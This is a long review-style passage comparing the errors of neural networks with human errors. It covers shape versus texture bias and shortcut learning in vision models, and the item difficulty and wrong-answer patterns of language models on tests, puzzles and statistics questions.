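Burgert and colleagues conclude that standard networks rely mainly on local shape, not texture. Their comparison is slightly uneven because, by their own measures, smoothing the images left about half of the texture, while shuffling small tiles left less than a fifth of the shape. But shuffling kept the texture intact, and ResNet-50 with basic training still lost almost three quarters of its accuracy. Texture alone was therefore not enough to maintain its accuracy, unless the artificial edges between tiles caused the loss.

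Because the two versions of ResNet-50 have the same design, much of the difference from people must come from training. CLIP retained almost the same accuracy as people in every row. But in the 2021 experiments it often got different pictures wrong than people did, so a model can depend on shape, texture and color about as much as people do without making the same errors.

### Does training for shape make errors more human-like?

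The best evidence that shape bias makes a network's errors more human-like comes from the ResNet-50 trained only on repainted pictures. It had a shape bias of 81% and made more human-like errors on the cue-conflict pictures, but its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell from 76% to 60%. Geirhos and colleagues kept accuracy near 76% by also training on the original pictures, but these networks had a shape bias of at most 35%. Their kappa with people was at most 0.10, about half that of the network trained only on repainted pictures.

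Other methods raise shape bias without making errors more human-like. Tuli and colleagues gave a ResNet and a Vision Transformer extra training on rotated, blurred, recolored or partly covered ImageNet pictures. Shape bias rose in both networks, but the ResNet's kappa with people fell and the transformer's did not change significantly. A higher shape bias is therefore weak evidence that a model's errors have become more like people's.

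### Shortcuts in the training data

A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general, such as the grass in many photographs of hares. *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* (Linsley and Serre, 2023) describes a Vision Transformer that relied on such background features to recognise a hare, while people looked almost exclusively at the animal's head.

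Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) show in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* how easily a shortcut can escape notice. They asked whether a picture of scattered lines contained a closed outline, a task that people are thought to solve by following the line around. People were right 88% of the time, and a ResNet-50 trained on the task was right 99.95% of the time. When the researchers changed the color or thickness of the lines, the network did little better than chance, but people still scored 91% when the lines were white instead of black.

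The researchers then trained a network that could see only patches of 33 by 33 pixels, too small to follow an outline. It still reached almost 90% accuracy because the pictures contained an accidental shortcut. The stray lines around the main outline were all fairly long, so the loose end of a short line meant that the main outline was open. ResNet-50 still did well when the researchers added short stray lines, which made this shortcut useless, so it probably relied on something else that the experiment did not identify.

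Shortcuts could also explain why different networks fail on so many of the same pictures. If networks with different designs learn from the same data, they may all find the same shortcuts. In an appendix to their 2021 study, Geirhos and colleagues tested two predictions of this theory:

- Two copies of one network trained on different data should agree less than two different networks trained on the same data.
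- A flexible network should agree more with another flexible network than with one whose design prevents it from using most shortcuts.

The table gives the kappa between a standard ResNet-50 and four other networks. VGG-16 is an older network with a different design.

| Compared with ResNet-50 | Sketches | Repainted pictures | Edge drawings | Silhouettes | Conflicting shape and texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
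| VGG-16, same data | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| ResNet-50 trained on repainted pictures | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| Small Vision Transformer (flexible) | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| BagNet-9 (constrained) | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.44 |

Both predictions held on all five sets, though one difference was small on silhouettes and the other was small on conflicting pictures. Unequal accuracy probably explains some of these differences. The network trained on repainted pictures should be much better at recognising them than a standard ResNet-50, and that gap in accuracy alone limits the kappa between the two networks. BagNet-9 is also much less accurate on ImageNet.

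Even without this problem, the first prediction tests only whether training data makes networks agree. It can't show that they share a shortcut, because networks that had learned valid features from the same data would also agree.

### The size and kind of the training data

Of the 52 models in the 2021 study, those trained on more than the standard ImageNet data had a higher kappa with people. Geirhos and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicted each network's kappa from its design, training method and amount of training data. The amount of data had the clearest effect, and transformers had a somewhat higher kappa than convolutional networks. Together, the three factors explained about half of the variation in kappa. The analysis did not adjust for how close each model's accuracy was to people's, so a higher kappa could reflect closer accuracy instead of more human-like errors.

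CLIP, which made the most human-like errors, differed from standard networks in several ways at once. It had seen far more pictures, it learned to match them with captions, and the version in the study was a Vision Transformer. Geirhos and colleagues tried to find out which difference mattered:

- *Amount of data.* Noisy Student had learned from a similar number of pictures, but its errors were much less like people's. Quantity alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, although another network had supplied Noisy Student's labels, while CLIP's came from the web.
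- *Better labels.* About 6% of ImageNet labels are wrong, so the team had CLIP relabel all 1.3 million pictures and trained a new ResNet-50 on the result. This network coped no better with distortions than an ordinary ResNet-50, and its errors were not much more like people's.
- *Learning from captions.* A version of CLIP built on ResNet-50 learned from captions too, but did very badly on most of the distorted pictures.

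The team concluded that neither the design nor the captions were enough without the other. Establishing this would also require a Vision Transformer trained on CLIP's 400 million pictures without the captions.

Training on much more data of the same kind has not raised kappa further. Wolff and colleagues tested OpenCLIP, a larger model of the same type trained on about two billion captioned pictures. It was right on 78% of the distorted pictures, compared with 71% for the original CLIP. Both models had a kappa of 0.28 with people. However, people were right on 72%, so OpenCLIP's accuracy was further from theirs than CLIP's was, which may have hidden some improvement in kappa.

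The kind of data also affects which features a network uses. When Burgert's team trained the same ResNet-50 design on different kinds of images, the network relied most on local shape in everyday photographs, more on color in medical images and more on texture in aerial and satellite pictures. Some researchers therefore try to make the training data more like a child's experience. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) imitates how human sight develops, starting with blurred pictures. Wolff and colleagues describe the resulting shape bias as competitive with that of other models.

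### Processing time, feedback and adversarial images

Feedback between visual areas may partly explain why people recognise objects in unusual poses much better when they can look for longer. But adding feedback to a network doesn't necessarily make its errors more human-like, as the results for CORnet-S showed.

Funke and colleagues re-examined tasks such as judging whether two shapes in a picture are the same, and concluded that networks might not need feedback for them. Earlier researchers had found that standard networks had trouble with this judgment, and suggested that such tasks call for feedback mechanisms like attention and working memory. Funke and colleagues warn that a mechanism can be enough for a task, or even be the one people use, without being the only way to do it.

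People and networks differ most on adversarial images, where a change that people barely notice can completely change a network's answer. An image designed to fool one network often fools others too, which Geirhos and colleagues see as a sign that networks learn the same shortcuts.

It is harder to say whether altered images affect people at all, because the answer depends on how the experimenter asks. Funke and colleagues cite work by Marin Dujmović and others showing that the choice of images and labels can determine whether people appear to respond like machines. Suppose a network mistakes an altered picture of a cat for a toaster. If people have to choose between "toaster" and "violin", many might pick "toaster" because of a faint resemblance, even if they would never have mistaken the cat for a toaster.

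In the 2021 study, training networks to resist adversarial images raised their shape bias and their kappa with people but lowered their accuracy on randomly distorted pictures.

### Blurring the picture

In 2023, Priyank Jaini, Kevin Clark and Robert Geirhos tested image-generating models as classifiers. These models learn to turn random noise into a picture that fits a description. To classify a photograph with one, researchers can add noise to the photograph and see which label best helps the model remove the noise. One of these models, Google's Imagen, had the highest kappa with people reported up to then and a shape bias of 99%. This raised the possibility that the human brain also uses an internal model of how objects look to recognise them.

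Wolff and colleagues found a simpler explanation. Imagen shrinks each picture to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail. When they shrank or blurred pictures before showing them to OpenCLIP, which can't generate images, its errors became more human-like than Imagen's:

| | Kappa with people | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 96% | 72% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 99% | 71% |
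| ViT-22B, a very large Vision Transformer | 0.26 | 87% | 80% |
| OpenCLIP | 0.28 | 60% | 78% |
| OpenCLIP, shrunken pictures | 0.35 | 91% | 75% |
| OpenCLIP, blurred pictures | 0.37 | 96% | 72% |

Blurring lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy by six points, to the same level as people's. This match alone makes a higher kappa possible. But Imagen's accuracy was also close to people's and its kappa was lower, so matching average accuracy can't be the whole explanation.

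Wolff and colleagues think blurring works because it gives the model roughly the information that people had. The eye's optics and the early stages of visual processing filter out fine detail, especially when a picture appears for only a fifth of a second. The team picked the best amount of blur using the same pictures on which they measured kappa, which could have inflated the result. However, a filter based on measurements of human vision published in 1979 did almost as well, with a kappa of 0.365.

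Some of the difference in errors comes from the experiment, because networks received detail that people had no time to see. People given more time would see more of that detail, and blurring might then make a model's errors less like theirs. Wolff and colleagues did not test this, partly because people with more time make too few errors to compare.

The results also don't rule out that generating images contributes to Imagen's human-like errors. A direct test would compare Imagen with and without the shrinking.

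### Training on human attention and judgments

Another approach is to teach networks which parts of a picture people use. Linsley and Serre collected this information with ClickMe, an online game in which players highlight the parts of a picture that identify the object. Players marked about a quarter of the ImageNet pictures, mostly highlighting animals' faces and the wheels and headlights of cars. As networks became more accurate on ImageNet, the parts they relied on at first matched people's choices more closely, but the match began to worsen among the most accurate networks.

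In 2022, Thomas Fel and colleagues, including Linsley and Serre, added the players' choices to the training of several networks, a method they call the neural harmonizer. The networks then relied on parts of the picture that were significantly more similar to the parts people use. The networks were trained to do this, so the result doesn't show that they also came to fail on the same pictures as people. The method also needs a lot of human labor, and Linsley and Serre hope that more natural training data and goals will eventually make it unnecessary.

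Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues train networks on people's judgments of which things are similar. They argue, as cited by Burgert and colleagues, that how well a network's concepts match people's depends more on what it learns from than on its size. A network that learns that a bear is more like a dog than like a book might make more sensible mistakes, even if it makes just as many. But models that are human-like on one visual task are not reliably human-like on others, so human-like judgments of similarity don't guarantee human-like errors.

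### Are neural networks good models of human vision?

Many vision scientists use neural networks as models of how people see, partly because activity in the networks can predict activity in the brain. In *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (2022), Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argued that this is a mistake because networks often match human accuracy using very different features and strategies. They say the field should reconsider what networks can teach us about vision. According to Linsley and Serre, Bowers and colleagues attribute these differences to the networks' architecture.

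Linsley and Serre accept that the mismatch exists and say it is getting worse as networks become more accurate, but they disagree about the cause. They blame the training data and goals, because the neural harmonizer brought existing networks closer to people without a new architecture. They also argue that improving neural networks is the most productive way forward, since no other kind of model comes close to human performance on visual tasks.

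In the blurring experiments, OpenCLIP's errors became more human-like without any change to its architecture, which supports Linsley and Serre's position on architecture. Its training did not change either, which counts against their position on training. OpenCLIP's kappa of 0.37 is still below the 0.43 between people, so architecture could account for some of the remaining difference.

Having no better alternative is a good reason to keep studying neural networks, but it isn't evidence that they see as people do. Stronger evidence would come from training a network on something like a child's visual experience and checking whether it then fails on the same pictures as people. Linsley and Serre say that early attempts with first-person video brought little benefit, possibly because there was too little video, and they suggest generating realistic 3D scenes instead.

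## Which questions language models and people find hard

Researchers usually measure the *item difficulty* of a written question by how often a given group of people or models fails it. They do this because written questions have no equivalent of blur, which an experimenter can increase to make a photograph harder to recognise. Comparing the failure rates of people and models shows whether they find the same questions hard.

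Papers on language models often confuse whether a model finds the same items hard as people do with whether it can predict which items people will fail. A model could do either without the other. An experienced teacher may know which fraction problems a class will fail without ever getting one wrong, and a pupil who makes the same errors as everyone else may have no idea which problems are hard.

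### Measuring difficulty

The simplest measure of difficulty is *item facility*, the share of test takers who answer an item correctly. Researchers can rank the items by facility for people and for models, then calculate Spearman's rank correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is 1 if the rankings are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Unlike kappa, it does not depend on how many errors each group makes. If models fail every item half as often as people do, the correlation is still 1.

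Item facility depends on who takes the test, since a question that 80% of medical students answer correctly may defeat nearly everyone else. *Item response theory*, a family of statistical models from educational testing, therefore estimates the difficulty of items and the ability of test takers separately. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, a test taker with ability θ answers an item of difficulty b correctly with probability

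P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)).

If ability equals difficulty, the probability of a correct answer is 50%. It is 73% if ability is one unit higher than difficulty, 88% if it is two units higher and 12% if it is two units lower. The researcher finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit a table of right and wrong answers.

For example, Li, Xu and colleagues (*RIDE*, 2026) fitted the Rasch model to 35 language models' answers to 2,000 advanced mathematics questions. The best model, QwQ-32B, answered 95% correctly and had an estimated ability of 2.81. The weakest, a version of Mistral 7B, answered 13% correctly and had an estimated ability of −3.43. On a question of difficulty 0, the formula gives QwQ-32B a 94% chance of success and the Mistral model a 3% chance.

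Multiple-choice tests often need a longer formula, because even someone who knows nothing can guess:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^−a(θ − b)).

Here c is the chance of guessing correctly, and a measures how sharply the item separates stronger from weaker test takers. With c = 0.25, someone whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 62.5% chance of answering correctly.

Item response theory is most useful when different people have answered different items. If everyone has answered every item, the Rasch model ranks the items in the same order as item facility, so a rank correlation is the same with either measure.

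A difficulty estimate also applies only to the kind of test taker it came from. The RIDE team stresses that its estimates describe difficulty for models, not for people. The team also reworded some questions, changed their numbers or added irrelevant details, assuming these changes would leave the questions equally hard for people. Models' accuracy fell from 80% to 69% even on the questions they had found easiest. This suggests that questions that are equally hard for people can differ in difficulty for models, but nobody tested the questions on people to check.

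### Errors on easy questions in early language models

In 2022 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, predicted that the mismatch between what people find hard and where models fail might shrink over time. Universitat Politècnica de València's press release *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable* cites this prediction and reports that the university's researchers found otherwise.

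*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, released between 2020 and 2023. The five kinds of task were adding numbers of up to 100 digits, solving anagrams, answering questions about cities, answering science questions, and transforming information, for example by putting a patient's drugs in alphabetical order.

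For most tasks, the team chose a feature that makes items harder for people, such as the number of carries in a sum or the number of letters in an anagram. It then used people's expectations to convert each feature into a score from 0 to 100, the percentage of failures expected from an average person. Unscrambling "efe" scored 18, and "ngiotuq" scored 50. The models answered 15 wordings of each item.

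Accuracy fell clearly as the difficulty score rose, except for the BLOOM models on addition. The models' errors were therefore less haphazard than Schneier and Sanders suggest. But the models also failed on easy items. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy at the lowest difficulty, and GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on items of medium or high difficulty. The only case with almost no errors was GPT-4 on easy science questions.

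Zhou and colleagues call this mismatch *difficulty discordance*. According to the press release, it persisted in OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024. However, the scores reflect how often people expected failure, which can differ from how often people fail. Studies that use real test results give a more direct comparison.

### School and professional tests

Test developers measure how hard new questions are by trying them on hundreds or thousands of people. Language models could replace some of these people if the models got the same questions wrong. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank, 2025) checked this with 18 open models and about 1,050 multiple-choice questions. Roughly half came from American school tests in reading, history and economics, and the rest from Cambridge reading tests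 for learners of English.

The team recorded the probability that each model gave to the correct option, averaged over four orderings of the options, rather than marking each answer right or wrong. It correlated these probabilities with the share of students who answered correctly. The correlation was highest on the easiest level of the Cambridge tests, where it ranged from 0.32 to 0.56 across models. It was weaker on most of the school tests, and larger models did not reliably match students better than small ones.

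On some history questions for fourth-graders, the correlation was even negative for some models, which were more confident of the right answer when a question was harder for an average pupil. A few such results could arise by chance, because the team tested many combinations of models and subjects.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, treated 21 language models as a class of students. They gave the models four tests whose difficulty for real students was known, then used the Rasch model to estimate how hard each question was for the language models.

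| Test | Questions | Rank correlation with difficulty for students | Solved by at least 90% of models: all questions | Solved by at least 90% of models: hardest third for students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 667 | 0.13 | 75.6% | 70.4% |
| Cambridge English reading | 793 | 0.31 | 35.6% | 22.1% |
| SAT reading and writing | 1,338 | 0.30 | 45.5% | 25.5% |
| SAT mathematics | 1,385 | 0.39 | 54.6% | 32.2% |

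On the medical test, the questions that students found hardest were barely harder for the models than the rest. On the other three tests, the difference was clearer, but nearly all the models still solved between a fifth and a third of the questions hardest for students.

Questions that students found easy but most models failed were very rare. On each test, they made up at most 1.3% of the easiest third of questions for students. This is a clear change from the models that Zhou's team tested, although the questions were also different. Any single model may still fail a few easy questions that the others solve.

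### Story analogies and equal accuracy

None of these comparisons holds accuracy equal. *Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models* (Inani, Kabra and colleagues, 2025) comes close. It used 18 problems from a classic psychology experiment. In one problem, a teacher sets fire to the principal's office after he raises his own salary and refuses to raise hers. The reader then chooses the more similar of two stories about a sailor who blows up his captain's cabin. In one version he does it in revenge for an unfair decision, and in the other out of impatience before the captain has decided anything.

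Each of the four models answered every problem 100 times, with the order of the two stories reversed in half of the runs. People were right 84.7% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B 85.4% of the time, but Llama's item-by-item correlations with people were the lowest of the four models. GPT-4o-mini was right only 70% of the time but had the highest correlation, 0.53, which was the only one that differed significantly from zero.

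With 18 items, a correlation of 0.53 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.8. Inani and colleagues also calculated eight correlations, testing each of four models with and without hints it had written for itself. If all the true correlations were zero and the eight were independent, the chance of finding at least one as significant as this one would still be nearly one in five. The results therefore can't show that GPT-4o-mini resembles people more than Llama does, or that Llama's errors are unrelated to people's.

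The team also tried a much simpler method. It used BERT, an older language model, to turn each story into a list of numbers, and then picked the story whose numbers were closer to those of the original. This was right on 78% of the problems, within seven points of human accuracy. But the correlation between its preference for the right story and people's accuracy was −0.03, which gives no sign that the same problems were hard for the method and for people.

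### Dutch word puzzles

*The Shared Word* (van Noord and Voors, 2026) is a newer and larger comparison, with 200 test puzzles. Each gives three clues to one Dutch word. For example, *advocaat* is the answer to clues describing a football coach, an alcoholic drink and a profession. The puzzles are not multiple choice, so lucky guesses are rare. Three native speakers attempted each puzzle, and their average accuracy was 54.0%.

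All three people failed on the same 43 puzzles, and all three solved another 57. If their errors had been unrelated, all three would have failed on only about 19 and solved only about 31, so people find many of the same puzzles hard. The next table shows how three models did on puzzles that none, one, two or all three of the people solved.

| Model | All 200 | None (43) | One (47) | Two (53) | All three (57) |
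|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 39.3% | 21.3% | 33.3% | 41.5% | 55.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, without reasoning | 54.1% | 34.9% | 44.0% | 59.1% | 72.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with maximum reasoning | 88.8% | 72.5% | 90.4% | 93.4% | 95.3% |

When GPT-5.6 Luna answered without reasoning (without first working through the problem in writing), its accuracy was almost exactly the same as people's. If its errors had been unrelated to theirs, it would have scored about 54% in every column. Instead, it did much better on puzzles that people found easy, so the model and the people found broadly the same puzzles hard. There were still many exceptions in both directions. The model failed about 16 of the 57 puzzles that all three people solved, and it solved about 15 of the 43 that all three failed.

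GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that none of the three people solved. These puzzles were still harder for it than the ones that all three people solved. Its error rate on them was 27.5%, nearly six times as high, and they accounted for more than half of its errors. Van Noord and Voors inspected the 43 puzzles and found no single reason for the model's success. They think it is better than people at coming up with candidate words and checking them against the clues.

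Familiarity probably explains some of the shared difficulty. Models and people both tended to be more accurate when the answer appeared more often in Dutch news text, with correlations of 0.45 for models and 0.34 for people. The length of the clues and whether they contained names made little difference to either group's accuracy.

### Why the correlations are often weak

A weak correlation can mean that people and models find different questions hard, but it has several other possible causes, including a small number of questions, as with the 18 analogies. The medical test had 667 questions, so its correlation of 0.13 has a confidence interval of only about 0.06 to 0.2, and the weak relationship there isn't just due to chance in which questions were chosen.

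Another cause is that a nearly perfect model makes too few errors to rank the questions. Suppose that people's results rank 100 questions from easiest to hardest without ties, and that a model fails only the hardest ones:

| Questions the model fails | Rank correlation with difficulty for people |
|---|---|
| The 50 hardest | 0.87 |
| The 10 hardest | 0.52 |
| The single hardest | 0.17 |

The model's errors fit human difficulty as well as possible in every row, but the correlation falls because the model's scores on most questions are tied. Pooling many models helps only if some of them fail. On three quarters of the medical questions, at least 19 of the 21 models were right, so these questions could have only three levels of difficulty for the models (19, 20 or 21 correct). Inani and colleagues suspect a similar ceiling effect in their study, where the self-written hints raised all four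 models' accuracy but lowered the correlation with people for three of them.

Säuberli and colleagues partly avoided this problem by using probabilities, because a model can answer two questions correctly but give one of the correct answers a lower probability. But the largest models put almost all their probability on a single option, so the team had to spread the probabilities out to make them resemble the students' answers. It used those same answers to choose how much to spread them, and therefore regards its results as a best case for the models.

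Averaging over people can also hide a resemblance. Suppose a class takes a test on fractions and geometry, and half the students never learned fractions while the other half never learned geometry. Every question has a 50% failure rate, so all the questions look equally hard. A model that fails only the fraction questions makes the same errors as half the class, though comparing it with the class average can't reveal this. Averaging does help cancel out lucky guesses and careless slips, but much of that luck remains when only three people attempt each puzzle, as in the Dutch study.

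### Comparisons of whole tasks

Some studies compare the difficulty of whole tasks instead of single items. *HUME* (El Assadi, Chung and colleagues, 2025) tested people and nine language models on the same 19 combinations of task and language, such as judging the sentiment of Arabic texts or ranking documents by relevance. The rank correlation between people's and models' scores was 0.52, so models tended to do well on the tasks that people did well on.

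This doesn't show whether people and models fail on the same questions, because both could find one task easier than another and still miss completely different items within each. The estimate is also rough, because the human scores come from one or two people and usually 20 to 50 items per task. Some of the answer keys were doubtful too. In a task that asked which emotion a message expressed, the two annotators agreed on only about half of the messages. Doubtful keys, like the wrong labels in ImageNet, can make people and models look more alike than they are.

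Hardy (2026), in *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, found no such relationship in the grading of children's short written answers. He combined 890 published results on ten grading tasks and measured each task's difficulty for people by how much human graders disagreed with each other. That disagreement did not predict how well models agreed with the human graders, and some of the tasks that were easiest for people were the hardest for models. Models were worse at grading answers about a text the children had read than answers to science questions.

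Ten tasks are too few to rule out a moderate relationship in either direction. Graders can also disagree because the grading rules are vague, so their disagreement is an imperfect measure of difficulty.

### Predicting which questions people will fail

In their study of 21 models and four tests, Li and colleagues also asked each model to estimate how hard every question would be for students. They gave the model the correct answer, so it did not have to solve the question first. Averaged over models, the rank correlation between the estimates and the real difficulty was 0.13 on the medical test, 0.30 on the Cambridge test, 0.29 on SAT reading and writing, and 0.41 on SAT mathematics.

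These figures are almost the same as the correlations for the models' own failures. The paper concludes that models' failures match students' difficulties even less well than the models' estimates do, but this is true only of the better estimators. The best estimator, GPT-4.1, had an average correlation of 0.44. GPT-5 solved the most questions of any model in the study but averaged only 0.34, which supports the idea that solving questions and judging their difficulty are different skills.

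The models' estimates of difficulty agreed more with one another than with the students' results. They clustered at the easy end of the scale, so the models underestimated how hard the questions were for students. Averaging the estimates can't remove a bias that the models share. Combining the best models' estimates raised the correlation on SAT mathematics from 0.56 to 0.66, but adding more models made the result worse on the medical test.

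The team then asked the models to play a weak, average or strong student. This usually changed their accuracy on the questions by less than one percentage point, so a model told to be a weak student still gave the right answers. Averaging a model's difficulty estimates over the roles improved them, raising GPT-5's correlation from 0.34 to 0.47. Li and colleagues attribute this to random variation cancelling out, not to successful imitation of students.

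They also report that models can't predict their own errors. When a question that a model failed was paired with one it solved, the model had rated the failed one as harder only 56% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. But the models were estimating how hard the questions would be for students, and they could see the correct answers. A model that predicted students' difficulty perfectly would also do badly on this test if it failed different questions from students. Measuring self-knowledge would require asking the model how likely it is to be right before showing it the answer.

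### Newer models and simulated students

Newer models are not always better at judging difficulty. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, asked models to label 1,443 reading and writing questions from a college admission test as easy, medium or hard. With standard settings, GPT-4.1 was the most accurate, at 53.5%. The newer GPT-5.4 was less accurate and tended to underestimate difficulty, and all the models had trouble recognising hard questions. The study supports the 2025 results but is not fully independent of them, because the two studies share three authors and probably some questions.

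The team scored the labels with a version of kappa that penalises calling a hard question easy more than calling it medium. GPT-4.1 reached 0.578 with its best settings. ConvBERT, a much smaller language model that the team trained on about 1,000 questions of known difficulty, reached 0.625. The gap is small for a test set of 217 questions, but it suggests that examples of what students find hard can make up for a large difference in general ability. The wording of a question may reveal only part of its difficulty. When the team converted the questions into numbers that represent their meaning, easy, medium and hard ones were thoroughly mixed.

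Another approach is to tell the model which skills a student lacks, instead of only that the student is weak. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration*, tried this with 15 fraction-subtraction problems that 536 middle-school students had solved. Experts had already identified five skills that the problems require, such as borrowing from a whole number. Each simulated student had either mastered or lacked each skill, which gives 32 possible profiles. The model read a profile in plain language and answered all 15 problems in the role of that student.

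Gemini 3.0 Flash with reasoning switched on was the most successful case. When the prompt asked only for a typical student's answers, the rank correlation between the estimated difficulties and those for real students was 0.24. It rose to 0.86 with profiles drawn at random, and to 0.90 with profiles drawn in the proportions found among the real students. The typical error in the estimated difficulties fell from 6.31 units on the Rasch scale to 1.30 and then 0.90.

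The profiles probably help because they specify what the model should get wrong. A simulated student who can't borrow in subtraction should fail every problem that requires it, so problems that need more skills become harder. Much of the information about difficulty therefore comes from the experts' list of skills and, in the last condition, some comes from the students' own answers.

The correlation of 0.86 is based on only 15 problems, so its confidence interval runs from roughly 0.6 to 0.95. It may also be too high because Gemini 3.0 Flash was the best of eight model configurations. Zhou, Liu and colleagues cite a similar result by Acquaye and colleagues (2026) on a broader test. That study had models play students at the four official achievement levels of the American school mathematics test, in the same proportions as in the population, and obtained correlations of 0.75 to 0.82. Both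 results are in mathematics, where it is relatively easy to say which skills a student lacks. Doing the same for reading comprehension or medical diagnosis would probably be harder.

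## Human-like and unlike wrong answers in language and speech

A model and a group of students may give the same wrong answers when they fail, even if they find different questions hard. Language models seem likely to share people's mistakes because they learn from text people wrote, including their errors. But people know many things too obvious to write down, and models may make mistakes where they need that knowledge.

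### Students' favorite wrong answers

Test writers often base the wrong options in a multiple-choice question, called distractors, on common misconceptions. Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025), in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, checked whether models choose the same distractors as students. They used 3,202 four-option questions, each answered by at least 50 students, and ten models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a network learns).

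The researchers tested each model in two ways. In one, the model saw all the options and chose a letter. In the other, it saw only the question, and the researchers calculated the probability it assigned to the text of each answer. The table shows how often a model's wrong answer was the distractor that most students chose. Random choice among three distractors would give 33%.

| Model | Accuracy, letters | Errors on students' favorite, letters | Accuracy, texts | Errors on students' favorite, texts |
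|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 44.4% | 51.6% | 33.9% | 39.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.7% | 51.4% | 47.4% | 43.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 86.4% | 59.3% | 58.7% | 42.6% |

Students answered 60.5% of questions correctly on average, almost exactly the same as Llama 3.1 8B when it answered by choosing a letter. At this accuracy, about half of the model's errors were the wrong answer students chose most often.

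Students who get a question wrong don't all choose the favorite wrong answer either, so a model that always chose it would not be human-like. The paper's alignment scores allow a rough estimate of how often students choose it. The score for a wrong answer is the share of students who chose it, divided by the share who chose the favorite. Qwen2.5 0.5B spread its errors fairly evenly when the researchers compared texts, and its average score was 0.65. This implies that the other two distractors together attracted about 0.85 times as many students as the favorite. The favorite therefore accounted for about 1/1.85, or 54%, of students' wrong answers. When models chose letters and got a question wrong, they picked the favorite about as often as students who got it wrong.

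This close resemblance doesn't prove that the models learned students' misconceptions. A distractor that looks a lot like the right answer will tempt anyone who half knows the subject, however they learned it.

### Believable conclusions

Psychologists have long known that people tend to accept a bad argument when they believe its conclusion. For example, someone might argue that all dogs have hearts and some animals with hearts are black, so some dogs are black. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow, because the black animals with hearts might all be cats. The flaw is easier to see if "black" is replaced with "fish", because the conclusion is then that some dogs are fish.

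For *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues wrote new problems that asked whether an argument was valid, and gave them to people and to several models, including PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5. People and models both tended to call an argument valid if its conclusion was believable. The two groups also tended to fail the same individual problems, even after the researchers allowed for how believable the conclusion was and whether the argument was valid.

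The errors of people and models were less alike on the Wason selection task, a classic logic puzzle. In one example, four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The task is to choose the two cards that could show that the rule is false. The correct choice is D and 7, but people often choose D and 3, the two that the rule mentions. Models made this mistake less often than people, but more often chose the equivalent of F together with a number, although nothing on the back of the F could break the rule.

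That difference is less certain than the effect of belief. Models were more accurate than people on this task, and the kinds of errors they made depended partly on how the researchers calculated the models' answers from probabilities. With a simpler calculation, some models' errors were closer to people's. People also clicked on one card at a time, while models had to give both cards in a single answer.

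### Misreading significance tests

A p-value measures how surprising a result would be if there were no real effect. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05, and many then treat anything above 0.05 as evidence of no effect. This is a mistake, since 0.049 and 0.051 are practically the same evidence.

McShane, Gal and Duhachek (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania*, tested 12 models, most of them from 2024, on three questions that two of the same authors had earlier put to academic researchers. In one question, patients in group A lived 8.2 months on average and those in group B lived 7.5, and the respondent must say which group in the study lived longer. The answer is A whatever the p-value, because the question is only about those patients. Researchers were still much more likely to answer correctly when the p-value was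 below 0.05.

Many of the models made the same mistake as human researchers. When asked which of two drugs was more likely to help a patient, they almost always chose the better-performing drug when the p-value was 0.049 but very rarely when it was 0.051, according to Kellogg Insight's *When AI Thinks Too Much Like a Human* (2025). The earlier studies of researchers used no p-values between 0.025 and 0.075, so they can't show whether researchers' answers change as abruptly.

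Other errors were less human-like. In one version of the question about survival, each option began with a reminder that it concerned only the people in the study. Removing that reminder barely changed researchers' answers but made the models considerably less accurate. Without it, Claude 3 Sonnet answered in more than half of 3,000 trials that the groups had lived equally long. ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo answered in 258 of 6,000 trials that group A had died sooner, an error that confusion about significance can't explain.

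The models also received a warning from the American Statistical Association against relying on thresholds, but it did not help and may have made matters worse. McShane and colleagues suspect the warning drew more attention to p-values. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model from January 2025, still changed its answers at the 0.05 threshold on two of the three questions. These results don't show whether current models do the same.

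### The car wash question

In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* (Wunderlich, 2026), a test by the software company Opper, put the question to each model ten times. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, were right every time, and 33 were never right. The typical reason given for walking was that it would save fuel on such a short trip.

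Of the 10,000 people who answered the same question, 28.5% also chose to walk, although this looks like an error that no person would make. Some may have clicked without reading. But random clicking could explain all the wrong answers only if 57% of the people did it, so many were probably fooled by the question.

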